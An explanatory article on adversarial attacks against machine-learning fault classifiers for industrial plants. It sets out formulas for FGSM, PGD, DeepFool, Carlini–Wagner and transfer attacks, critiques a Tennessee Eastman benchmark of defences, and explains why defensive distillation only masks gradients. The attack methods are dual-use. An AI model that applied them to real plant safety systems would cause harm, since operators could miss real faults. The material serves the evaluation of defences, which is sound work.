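# Why common adversarial defences fail to cover all attack types at once in safety-critical machine learning

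## Attacks, defences and what each defence assumes

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the data that a machine-learning model reads or learns from, intended to make its output wrong. Most research on these attacks has focused on image recognition, but industrial plants now use similar models to diagnose faults, detect intruders and replace slow physics simulations. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues list factories, power plants and oil and gas facilities among the places where security systems are starting to use machine learning. Dozens of defences exist, but most are designed against a particular kind of attack, and a model that withstands that kind can still be vulnerable to another.

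### A hundred small changes

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) attacked fault classifiers for the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test bed. The plant produces 52 sensor values at every time step. Each classifier reads the last 32 steps, or 1,664 numbers, and classifies them as normal or as one of 28 fault types. The researchers first rescaled every sensor to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of that sensor's standard deviation.

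A smaller version of this example has 100 readings and a simple classifier, which multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results and reports a fault if the total is above zero. Every weight is +1 or −1, and a real fault produces a score of 4. An attacker who can change each reading by at most 0.1 lowers the readings with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, each by the full 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1, so all 100 together lower it from 4 to −6, and the classifier reports normal operation.

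*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that an attack can shift the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change to any input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. Here that is 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10. Random noise of the same size has a typical effect of only about 1 (0.1 times the square root of 100), because its positive and negative effects on the score mostly cancel, and the fault would nearly always still show. Withstanding sensor noise is therefore a much easier test for a model than withstanding an attack.

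Real classifiers are not linear, and researchers disagree about how well the example applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same sum to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on actual networks, found more non-linearity in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, and concluded that the assumption was false. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its attacked version and found that the score of the attacker's chosen class changed almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true, since a line with many small kinks may still be nearly straight. The sum explains why having many inputs helps an attacker, but its exact figures hold only for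 linear models.

### Measuring the size of a change

The limit of 0.1 in the example is a perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the largest change that a test allows the attacker to make. The budget has to be measured in some norm, which is a way of measuring size. The L-infinity norm takes the largest single change, L2 the Euclidean length, L1 the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and L0 the number of readings that changed at all. Two ways of lowering the example's score from 4 to exactly 0, the edge of a wrong answer, have very different sizes under these norms.

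| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading moves by 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 | 100 |
| One reading moves by 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A defence tuned to L-infinity changes of 0.1 does not cover the single sensor that moves by 4. Carlini and Wagner say that each domain needs its own distance measure and that no measure matches human perception perfectly, even for images. In a plant, the relevant limits are what an attacker could alter and what an operator or a plausibility check would notice, and neither has to correspond to any of the four norms.

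### What the attacker touches, and what the attacker knows

Evasion attacks alter the input of a trained model, as in the example. Poisoning attacks alter the training data or the training process. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, distinguish between injecting false samples, modifying existing ones and tampering with the learning procedure. Poisoning can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. Other attacks extract confidential information without changing the model's output. Model stealing uses the model's answers to copy it, and membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. An attacker can also use a stolen copy to practise evasion attacks.

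The attacker's goal also matters. An evasion attack on a fault classifier can hide a real fault or make the classifier report one that doesn't exist. Pauling and colleagues point out that a stream of false alarms can degrade a detection system even without a real intrusion. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "normal".

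Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network but not its weights. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence in use and is the hardest test of that defence. Carlini and Wagner assume full knowledge and call this both conservative and realistic, arguing that an outsider can often train a substitute for a hidden model.

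*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2025, uses much the same dimensions. According to a 2026 entry in the OECD's policy navigator, the taxonomy covers the life-cycle stage of an attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Five evasion attacks

In the formulas below, x is the original input, x′ is the attacked input, y is the correct label and θ is the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse and that ordinary training reduces.

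The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In FGSM, the attacker computes the slope of the loss for every input and moves each one by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This maximises a straight-line approximation of the loss under an L-infinity budget. The result is the worst possible change for a linear classifier, as in the example above, which was effectively FGSM, but only a quick estimate of the worst change for a network.

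Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the guess in smaller steps of size α and recomputes the slopes each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

Π stands for projection, which moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. PGD thus searches for the highest loss within the allowed set of changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot exclude isolated points with higher loss, and the conjecture applies only to changes within the allowed set.

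FGSM and PGD spend a fixed budget on doing as much damage as possible. DeepFool turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard begin with a linear classifier f that decides by the sign of its score, where the shortest route to the boundary has an exact formula:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Here r is the change and w the list of weights. In the running example f(x) is 4 and the squared length of w is 100, so each reading moves by 0.04, as in the first row of the table. For a network, the attacker replaces w with the local gradient, takes the step and repeats until the label flips. With many classes, the step goes towards the nearest boundary. The method seeks the smallest L2 change but is not guaranteed to find it. The paper also derives versions for other norms. The changed input ends barely across the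 boundary, with an overshoot of 2% in the paper's experiments, which matters later when a defence slightly alters inputs before they reach the model.

The Carlini–Wagner attack also seeks a small change, by minimising two things together:

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The first term is the size of the change δ under the chosen norm (the L2 version squares it). In the second, Z are the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities, and t is the class that the attacker wants. The term g measures how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score for t, and it reaches zero or below once the attack has succeeded. A search over the constant c balances the two terms, and κ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting attacks, using raw scores makes the attack robust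 against defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the second term and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the one that earlier papers had suggested most often, so a defence tested with it would have looked stronger than it was.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues print a different second term, which subtracts class numbers instead of class scores. As printed, the term gives the attack no gradient to follow, because a class number jumps from one value to the next. Their code may differ, but comparing "C&W" results across papers requires checking which function the attacker minimised.

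Transfer attacks need no access to the target's gradient. The attacker sends inputs to the target model O, records its answers and trains a substitute F to imitate them. The attack then runs on the substitute, for instance by FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(F, x, O(x)))

The attack maximises the *substitute's* loss, in the hope that O errs on the same input. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, with access only to the labels it returned. The classifier misclassified 84.24% of the crafted inputs. The two models can be of different types, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the method to decision trees and support vector machines, which are not neural networks.

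### Seven kinds of defence

Adversarial training shows the model attacked inputs with their correct labels during training. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a contest in which the defender picks the parameters that minimise the loss after an attacker has maximised it:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The protection depends on S, the set of allowed changes. A model that achieves a very low value in this formula is safe from every change inside S, whichever attack finds it, but has no guarantee against changes outside S. The defender therefore assumes that real attackers will stay within S and that the attack used in training comes close to the worst case there. The gain can be large when both assumptions hold. Goodfellow and colleagues cut one digit classifier's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size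 left it at 86.2% or more.

Defensive distillation trains one network, softens its output probabilities with a "temperature" setting, and trains a second network on those softened probabilities. The defence depends on the attacker following the second network's gradient without correcting for its scale, which the method distorts. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed this dependence by undoing the distortion.

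Gradient regularisation penalises the model during training when a tiny step along the gradient changes its output a lot, which makes the output flatter around the training data. It assumes that the attacker's change is small enough for the local slope to predict its effect, since the output can still change sharply further away.

Quantisation rounds every reading to a fixed grid, and the engineer retrains the model on the rounded data. Rounding erases a change that leaves a reading in the same grid cell, so the defence depends on changes being small compared with the grid and on the attacker not aiming for the edges between cells.

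An autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild clean data from a noisy copy. As a defence, it cleans each input before it reaches the classifier. The designer assumes that an attack looks like removable noise and that the attacker has not computed gradients through the autoencoder and classifier together. Brink and colleagues warn that any such cleaning can remove information the model needs.

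Detection tries to flag attacked inputs without changing the classifier, for example by comparing the classifier's outputs on the original input and a simplified version. It works only if attacks leave a trace that the attacker has not learned to suppress. In a plant, there must also be a safe way to respond to a flagged reading.

Certified methods try to prove that no change within a stated set can alter the answer. The proof requires no assumptions about the attacker's method or knowledge, but it still assumes that the attacker stays within the stated norm and budget. In the linear example, if no reading moves by more than 0.03, the score cannot fall by more than 3, so an input that scores 4 is still classified as a fault. Moving a single sensor's reading by 4 still defeats this classifier, because the certificate doesn't cover a change that large. Carlini and Wagner describe such proofs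 as a lower bound on robustness and successful attacks as an upper bound. In the example, the two bounds meet at 0.04 per reading. They wrote in 2016 that every attempt at such a proof for deep networks had required approximations.

### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model gets right. To judge a defence against several attacks, a tester can measure the model's accuracy on the whole test set under each attack and report the lowest. Union accuracy is stricter and counts an input only if the model gets it right under every attack on the list. These measures can differ even with only four inputs and two attacks.

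| Input | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Right under both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The lowest accuracy under any single attack is 50%, but the union accuracy is 0%. The lowest accuracy applies only if the attacker uses one method for the whole test set. A real attacker can choose the method separately for each input, and union accuracy measures performance in that case.

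Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, but it can be much lower. Suppose a model is 80% accurate under each of six attacks. Its union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, because each attack breaks a fifth of the inputs, and those fifths could overlap completely or together cover the whole test set. It is closer to 80% if the attacks tend to break the same fragile inputs. Pozdnyakov and colleagues report averages of this kind for their six attacks, but calculating union accuracy requires a record of which inputs failed under each attack.

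## Five defences against six attacks on simulated plant data

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested every defence in their study against every attack on three networks, so their results show where each defence fails as well as its average performance. Their version of the Tennessee Eastman data has 100 simulated runs for each fault type. Each run covers 100 hours of plant operation with a reading every three minutes, so a 32-step window holds about an hour and a half of data.

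### Three networks and six attacks

The largest of the three networks, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), has about 3.5 million parameters and takes all the numbers in the window as one long list. The gated recurrent unit network (GRU) has about 205,000 parameters and processes the window one step at a time, keeping a memory of earlier steps. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) is the smallest, with about 152,000 parameters, and applies filters along the time axis that use only current and earlier readings. Without an attack, the MLP classified 89% of windows correctly, the GRU 91% and the TCN 90%.

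Four of the six attacks are white-box: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The fifth is a transfer attack, which runs FGSM on a substitute MLP. The researchers call this "FGSM distillation", but it is different from defensive distillation, which is one of the defences. The sixth is random noise, which moves every reading up or down by the full budget with equal probability. The largest budget was 0.3 of a sensor's standard deviation.

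A budget of 0.03, a tenth of that, was enough to do most of the damage. The unprotected TCN's accuracy fell from 0.90 to between 0.47 and 0.52 under the five attacks designed to cause errors, while random noise of the same size left it at 0.83. The transfer attack was nearly as effective as the white-box attacks. Pozdnyakov and colleagues say it seems the easiest of the six to carry out and is potentially the most dangerous.

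### Results at the largest budget

The researchers chose each defence's settings on the TCN, the fastest of the three networks, and then used those settings on all three. The table shows the TCN's accuracy at a budget of 0.30. The mean and lowest value are calculated from the six published attack results, excluding the no-attack column.

| Defence | No attack | Noise | FGSM | Transfer FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Mean | Lowest |
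|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Quantisation | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Gradient regularisation | – | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
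| Defensive distillation | – | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Combination | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The paper has no table of clean accuracy for regularisation or distillation. Under the weakest random noise, with a budget of 0.015, regularisation scored 0.79 and distillation scored 0.91. The combined defence uses adversarial training and quantisation. The researchers tried it with a coarse and a fine grid. The clean accuracy of 0.89 is for the fine grid, which fits the other scores in the row.

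Which defence looks best depends on the attack used to test it. Testing only with FGSM and PGD would favour distillation, which scores 0.87 and 0.81 against adversarial training's 0.74 and 0.73. But distillation scores only 0.23 under Carlini–Wagner and 0.26 under the transfer attack, where the undefended network scores 0.33. Distillation hides the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow, but the transfer attack gets its gradient elsewhere. Testing only with DeepFool would favour quantisation, which scores 0.81 on that attack but 0.29 under FGSM. Adversarial training has the highest mean and the highest minimum score, but it does not have the sole top score against any single attack.

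A defence's mean accuracy across the attacks can hide a weak score. Pozdnyakov and colleagues claim "average effectiveness" for their combination, and its mean of 0.70 is the second highest. Five of its six scores lie between 0.74 and 0.76, and they outweigh the 0.42 under PGD. Ranked by lowest accuracy, the combination falls behind the autoencoder. Distillation also falls behind quantisation, despite having the higher mean. The mean would be the right measure if the attacker picked a method at random, but an attacker who can try several will use the one that works. Against that attacker, even the lowest accuracies in the last column are optimistic, since union accuracy can be lower still.

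Gradient regularisation is the clearest case of a defence that does harm. Under Carlini–Wagner, the regularised TCN gets 5% of windows right, against 19% for the unprotected one, and it also does worse under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. This happens only at larger budgets. At a budget of 0.03, the regularised network scores 0.77 under Carlini–Wagner and the unprotected one 0.48. The two are about level at 0.09, with 0.40 and 0.39, but at 0.12 the regularised network scores 0.28 and the unprotected one 0.35. Testing only up to 0.03 would therefore have shown a large improvement. The pattern fits the method's assumption that changes are small, and the researchers describe it as useful only for small budgets.

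### The other two networks

The researchers tuned the defences on the TCN, so the results for the MLP and the GRU are a modest check on whether the TCN's results come from the tuning. These are the lowest accuracies across the six attacks, again at 0.30.

| Defence | MLP | GRU | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
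| Quantisation | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Defensive distillation | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Combination | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The lowest accuracy under attack barely changes from one network to another with adversarial training or the autoencoder, and with regularisation it is lower than with no defence on all three. Quantisation's effect varies much more. It more than doubles the GRU's lowest accuracy but slightly reduces the MLP's. FGSM reduces the quantised MLP's accuracy to 0.19 and the unprotected MLP's only to 0.46. Most of that gap probably comes from FGSM being a weak attack on the unprotected MLP, which other attacks reduce to 0.24, rather than from rounding.

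### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training with PGD was the one real exception to this patchy protection, keeping all three networks above 0.70 under every attack at every budget tested. On the TCN, its scores fell only from 0.77 at the smallest budget to between 0.72 and 0.76 at the largest. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) similarly describes adversarial training as empirically the most practical method.

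Union accuracy can only be estimated as a rough range, because the tables don't record which windows failed under which attack. Suppose no attack corrects a window the model already had wrong. The adversarially trained TCN then starts from 0.77 and loses 0.01 to noise, 0.03 each to FGSM and the transfer attack, 0.04 each to PGD and DeepFool, and 0.05 to Carlini–Wagner. If these losses all fall on different windows, they add up to 0.20 and union accuracy is 0.57. If they overlap completely, it is 0.72. The same calculation gives a range of 0.05 to 0.53 for the autoencoder, and for quantisation and the combination the bottom of the range is zero. So adversarial training is the only one of these four defences for which the published numbers rule out near-zero accuracy against an attacker who picks the best of the six methods for each window.

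The researchers' training method explains much of this. Half of the training windows were normal and half carried PGD changes, with a budget drawn at random for each window from the whole range up to 0.3. The network had therefore seen PGD changes of every size in the test, and the other five attacks had to stay within the same limits. In terms of the min–max formula, all the test changes lay inside the set S that the training covered. In this test, training on one method did carry over to other methods inside S, but the results provide no evidence about changes outside it. Even inside S, the spread of budgets mattered, because a model trained only at 0.1 was not protected at 0.05 or 0.2.

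The defence lowers the TCN's accuracy on clean data from 0.90 to 0.77, so the network gets about 23 windows in 100 wrong instead of 10 even when no one is attacking the plant. The MLP and the GRU seem to lose about as much accuracy, since they score only 0.77 and 0.76 under the weakest noise. Pozdnyakov and colleagues attribute the loss to the attacked examples, which make it harder for the model to learn the dependencies that distinguish the faults.

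They also count the autoencoder among the "universal" methods, but that label is too generous. The autoencoder reduces the TCN's clean accuracy just as much, and the transfer attack then reduces accuracy by another 24 points, from 0.77 to 0.53.

### Misprints and weak attacks

Some of the published numbers are almost certainly wrong. In the MLP's table, the unprotected rows for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are identical at all eleven budgets, from 0.61 down to 0.24. A copying error is more likely than two different attacks agreeing to two decimals eleven times, and in that case the true baseline for one of them is missing. In the same table, the quantised MLP under PGD goes from 0.53 at a budget of 0.09 to 0.74 at 0.12, then to 0.38 at 0.15. A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so an effective attack should never do much worse with it. The 0.74 may be 0.47 with the digits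 swapped, since 0.47 would fit between its neighbours.

A smaller oddity is that the distilled and unprotected TCNs have the same accuracy under random noise at all eight budgets from 0.09 to 0.30. This may be a real result, since distillation is not meant to help against noise. Neither this oddity nor the errors in the MLP's table would change any of the TCN's lowest accuracies.

PGD's weakness on some models is a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues expected PGD to come close to the best that any gradient-based attack can do, but on the unprotected MLP it leaves accuracy at 0.46 for every budget from 0.09 to 0.30. The transfer attack, which doesn't use the MLP's own gradient, lowers accuracy to 0.31 within the same limit. PGD therefore failed to find a damaging change that exists within the budget for at least 15% of the test windows. If the DeepFool row is correct, the figure is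 22%. On the unprotected TCN, Carlini–Wagner lowers accuracy by ten points more than PGD does, whereas on the GRU PGD is the strongest of the six attacks. The paper's description of PGD omits the number and size of the steps, so it is hard to tell whether better settings would have closed these gaps.

This weakness affects high scores more than low ones. When an attack takes the regularised network down to 0.05, the network has failed, and a better attack could only lower the score further. The 0.72 for adversarial training is an upper bound, and the true score could be lower if the six attacks searched poorly. PGD also generated the training examples, so a weak PGD may have weakened the defence as well as the test.

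Small differences in the tables are not very reliable either. The researchers report a spread for clean accuracy, about 0.01 for the TCN, but none for the attack results. A second training run may well erase a gap of one or two points between two defences, but it almost certainly would not erase the gap between 0.72 and 0.42.

### Attacks that the benchmark left out

All six attacks, even DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, obey the same L-infinity limit, so the benchmark leaves out an intruder who controls one instrument and can change its readings a lot. Moving that sensor by three standard deviations throughout a window alters only 32 of the 1,664 numbers, but the change is ten times the largest the study allows. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* studies single-variable changes on the same simulated plant and on a dataset of steel plates, and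 finds fault classifiers vulnerable to them. Like the defence that did so well in the benchmark, the paper's proposed remedy is adversarial training, but against the one-variable attack itself. The benchmark defence was trained on small changes to all the sensors, so its score doesn't measure how well it would handle one large change.

The benchmark also lacks adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. *FDD Defense*, the public code library from AIRI, the Moscow institute where several of the researchers work, lists the same six standard attacks and no adaptive versions. This matters less for adversarial training, which adds no component for an attacker to get round, so a well-run PGD attack on the trained network is already close to an adaptive one. Quantisation and the autoencoder each add a component, and their scores could fall considerably under an attack designed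 to get round it.

FGSM must have used the distilled network's own, misleading gradient. If the researchers had computed the attack on the original network and applied the result to the distilled one, it would have been another transfer attack and should have done roughly as much damage as the transfer attack did. Instead, the distilled TCN kept an accuracy of 0.87.

*TaFD* (2026), a recent defence for images, illustrates what an adaptive test adds. Its classifier guesses which kind of attack an image carries and routes the image accordingly. The paper's adaptive attack is designed both to cause a wrong answer and to fool this routing, with an adjustable weight on each goal. As the weight on fooling the routing increases, the router's accuracy falls, by a lot for some kinds of attack and hardly at all for others. The main results cover seven attacks, including L-infinity and L2 versions of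 the same method and several that shift colours, so they go beyond a single norm. But the summary column is again an average over the seven.

### From simulated windows to a plant

The benchmark makes the attacker too strong in some ways. It lets the attacker choose changes for each window separately. In the example in AIRI's library, the window moves forward one step at a time, so a single reading appears in 32 successive windows and can have a different altered value in each. Someone who controls the classifier's input memory could do that, but someone who tampers with a sensor or its cable can send only one value per reading, which all 32 windows then share. The benchmark attacker can also alter all 52 sensors at once, which few real intruders could do.

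*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) shows how much such assumptions matter. It tests a different time-series classifier, one that helps align crystal collimators, devices that remove stray particles from an accelerator beam. The paper compares different sets of allowed changes and checks that each attacked series respects the limits for each channel and changes the classifier's answer after the real preprocessing has run. With a naive model of what an attacker can alter, the classifier looked substantially less robust than it was. Something similar could be true of the Tennessee Eastman classifiers, so the benchmark may overstate the danger from sensor tampering, although its weak PGD understates the danger from an attacker with full access to the inputs.

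Accuracy is also a crude measure for a safety system. It treats mistaking one fault for another as just as bad as reporting a fault as normal operation, although only the second mistake leaves operators unaware that something is wrong. It can also hide faults that a model never detects. *SensorSCAN* (2022) gives separate detection rates for each fault on Tennessee Eastman data, and in one of its comparisons four methods all detect faults 3, 9 and 15 in 0% of cases, while the best of them detects several other faults every time. Those methods learn without labelled examples, and the benchmark's networks may do better on these faults. But an overall accuracy of 0.77 could come from a model that is slightly worse on every fault or from one that misses a few faults entirely, and a plant engineer would want to know which. The benchmark's description of the data also omits the share of normal windows,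 so readers cannot tell how far an accuracy of 0.31 is above that of a program that always answers "normal".

The figures therefore rest on one set of experiments with one simulator. The code is public, so rerunning the experiments with stronger attacks would be fairly easy, although the library's list of defences doesn't include the autoencoder. Moving to real data is harder. *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), which accompanies a benchmark of anomaly detectors on a pilot-scale chemical distillation plant, says that simulators allow fair comparisons but lack the noise and irregular faults of real plants, so it remains unclear how well models tested on them will work in practice. That concern is about ordinary faults. The uncertainty is greater for a model under attack, because real sensor noise could hide a small malicious change from the operators, or could swamp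 it before it affects the classifier.

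## Defences that only hide the gradient

Gradient masking makes a model's gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. Defensive distillation is the best-known example. On the simulated chemical plant, it kept accuracy at 0.87 against FGSM but only 0.23 against Carlini–Wagner. Most of that gap results from how computers store very small numbers.

### Temperature and rounding

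The last layer of a classifier turns raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of class i and T is the temperature, which is 1 in an ordinary network. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the scores, so the probabilities are more even.

To distil a network, an engineer first trains a "teacher" at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its output probabilities to label every training example. These soft labels carry more information than a class name. For example, a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The engineer then trains a second network of the same design, the "student", on the soft labels at the same temperature, and sets the student's temperature back to 1 before use.

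That last step stops the attacks. The softmax divides every score by 100 during training, so the student learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a handwritten-digit classifier's scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 500. At temperature 100 the lead counts as 5, and the correct class gets a probability of about 0.993. At temperature 1 the lead counts in full, which leaves the other class with about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use cannot go below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. (64-bit numbers could still hold it.)

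FGSM needs the slope of the loss. With two classes, the slope with respect to the lead is −(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the correct class.

| Network | Lead | Temperature | 1 − p | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 |
| Student in training | 500 | 100 | 0.0067 | −0.000067 |
| Student in use | 500 | 1 | 10⁻²¹⁷, stored as 0 | 0 |

The gradient for each sensor reading is this slope multiplied by the reading's effect on the lead. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the slope is very small. But when the slope is zero, the gradient and its sign are also zero, and the attack returns the input unchanged.

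None of this makes the student's decisions safer. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which score is highest, so an idealised student whose scores were exactly 100 times the teacher's would make the same decision on every input, attacked or not, and would still look immune to FGSM.

### The original claim and how it fell

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour images. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The attack changes a few pixels by a large amount and stops at 112 pixels. It was run on 100 images from each dataset, with each image targeted at all nine wrong classes, so each success rate comes from 900 attempts with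 a single attack.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the result to distillation making the model smoother. They showed that for fixed scores, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input. They then argued that the weights preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returns to 1, but called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis. The argument is weak because it assumes fixed scores, whereas training at a high temperature makes the scores grow to match.

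In the original measurements of defensive distillation, 7,908 of 10,000 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ at temperature 100, compared with 8 without distillation. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which can barely represent such numbers. Gradients this small suggest a saturated softmax more than a smooth model.

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in 2016 with small changes to the same attack. They divided the scores by the temperature before the softmax, followed the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack made the network assign their chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but there is no sign in it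 that distillation helped.

In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM. This added little independent confirmation, because FGSM, like the first attack, took its gradient from the saturated output.

The full Carlini–Wagner attack compares raw scores, and the slope of a difference between two scores does not shrink when the scores grow. Carlini and Wagner report 100% success against distilled networks under L0, L2 and L-infinity. Their conclusion that distillation "added almost no value" is slightly too harsh, because the average L2 change that the attack needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and nearly doubled on colour images, from 0.33 to 0.60.

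Dividing the scores by the temperature should also restore the gradient for FGSM, but Carlini and Wagner say that distillation still resisted the attack and that they could not explain why. Rounding therefore explains why FGSM fails on an unmodified student, but perhaps not all of its weakness against distillation.

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks also defeat the defence, including TGSM, a version of the sign attack aimed at a chosen wrong class. Going by the slope formula, this may be because the loss for a chosen wrong class depends on that class's own probability, p, which is close to 0, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the slope does not vanish. This holds only if the software computes the logarithm without first rounding the probability to zero.

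*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to address its numerical instabilities. Removing the rounding also gives the attacker a usable gradient again, so an extended version would need another source of protection.

### When a weaker attack does better

A white-box attacker can always ignore the model's parameters and run a black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a black-box attack does more damage in a test, the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that exist, and the model's accuracy under that white-box attack is weak evidence of its robustness.

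*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this among five warning signs of gradient masking. The distilled TCN from the plant benchmark shows three of them.

| Warning sign | Distilled TCN |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Yes: 0.26 under the transfer attack, 0.87 under FGSM and 0.81 under PGD |
| Random changes succeed where gradient attacks fail | Yes: 0.42 under random noise |
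| A larger budget barely helps the attack | Yes: FGSM leaves 0.87 at every budget from 0.06 to 0.30 |
| One step beats many steps | No: PGD does slightly more damage than FGSM |
| An attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs | Not tested |

Random noise does far more damage than FGSM with the same budget. At least 45% of the windows survive FGSM but not the noise, and at least 61% survive FGSM but not the transfer attack. For these windows, FGSM misses harmful changes that are easy to find.

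A defence can mask gradients and still provide some real robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) says that high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy indicates a mixture of the two. The plant results show no such robustness from distillation. Under the transfer attack, the distilled networks do no better than the undefended ones at any budget, except for the GRU at 0.30. There the undefended score falls abruptly from 0.39 to 0.28, which is probably a misprint for 0.38.

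Pozdnyakov and colleagues call distillation a gradient-masking technique, but they write that it protects well against the "gradient-based" FGSM and PGD. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also use gradients, and they damage the distilled TCN far more. Distillation protects only against an attacker who takes the gradient of the wrong quantity. Carlini–Wagner's success also suggests that the benchmark's code compares class scores, unlike the formula in the paper.

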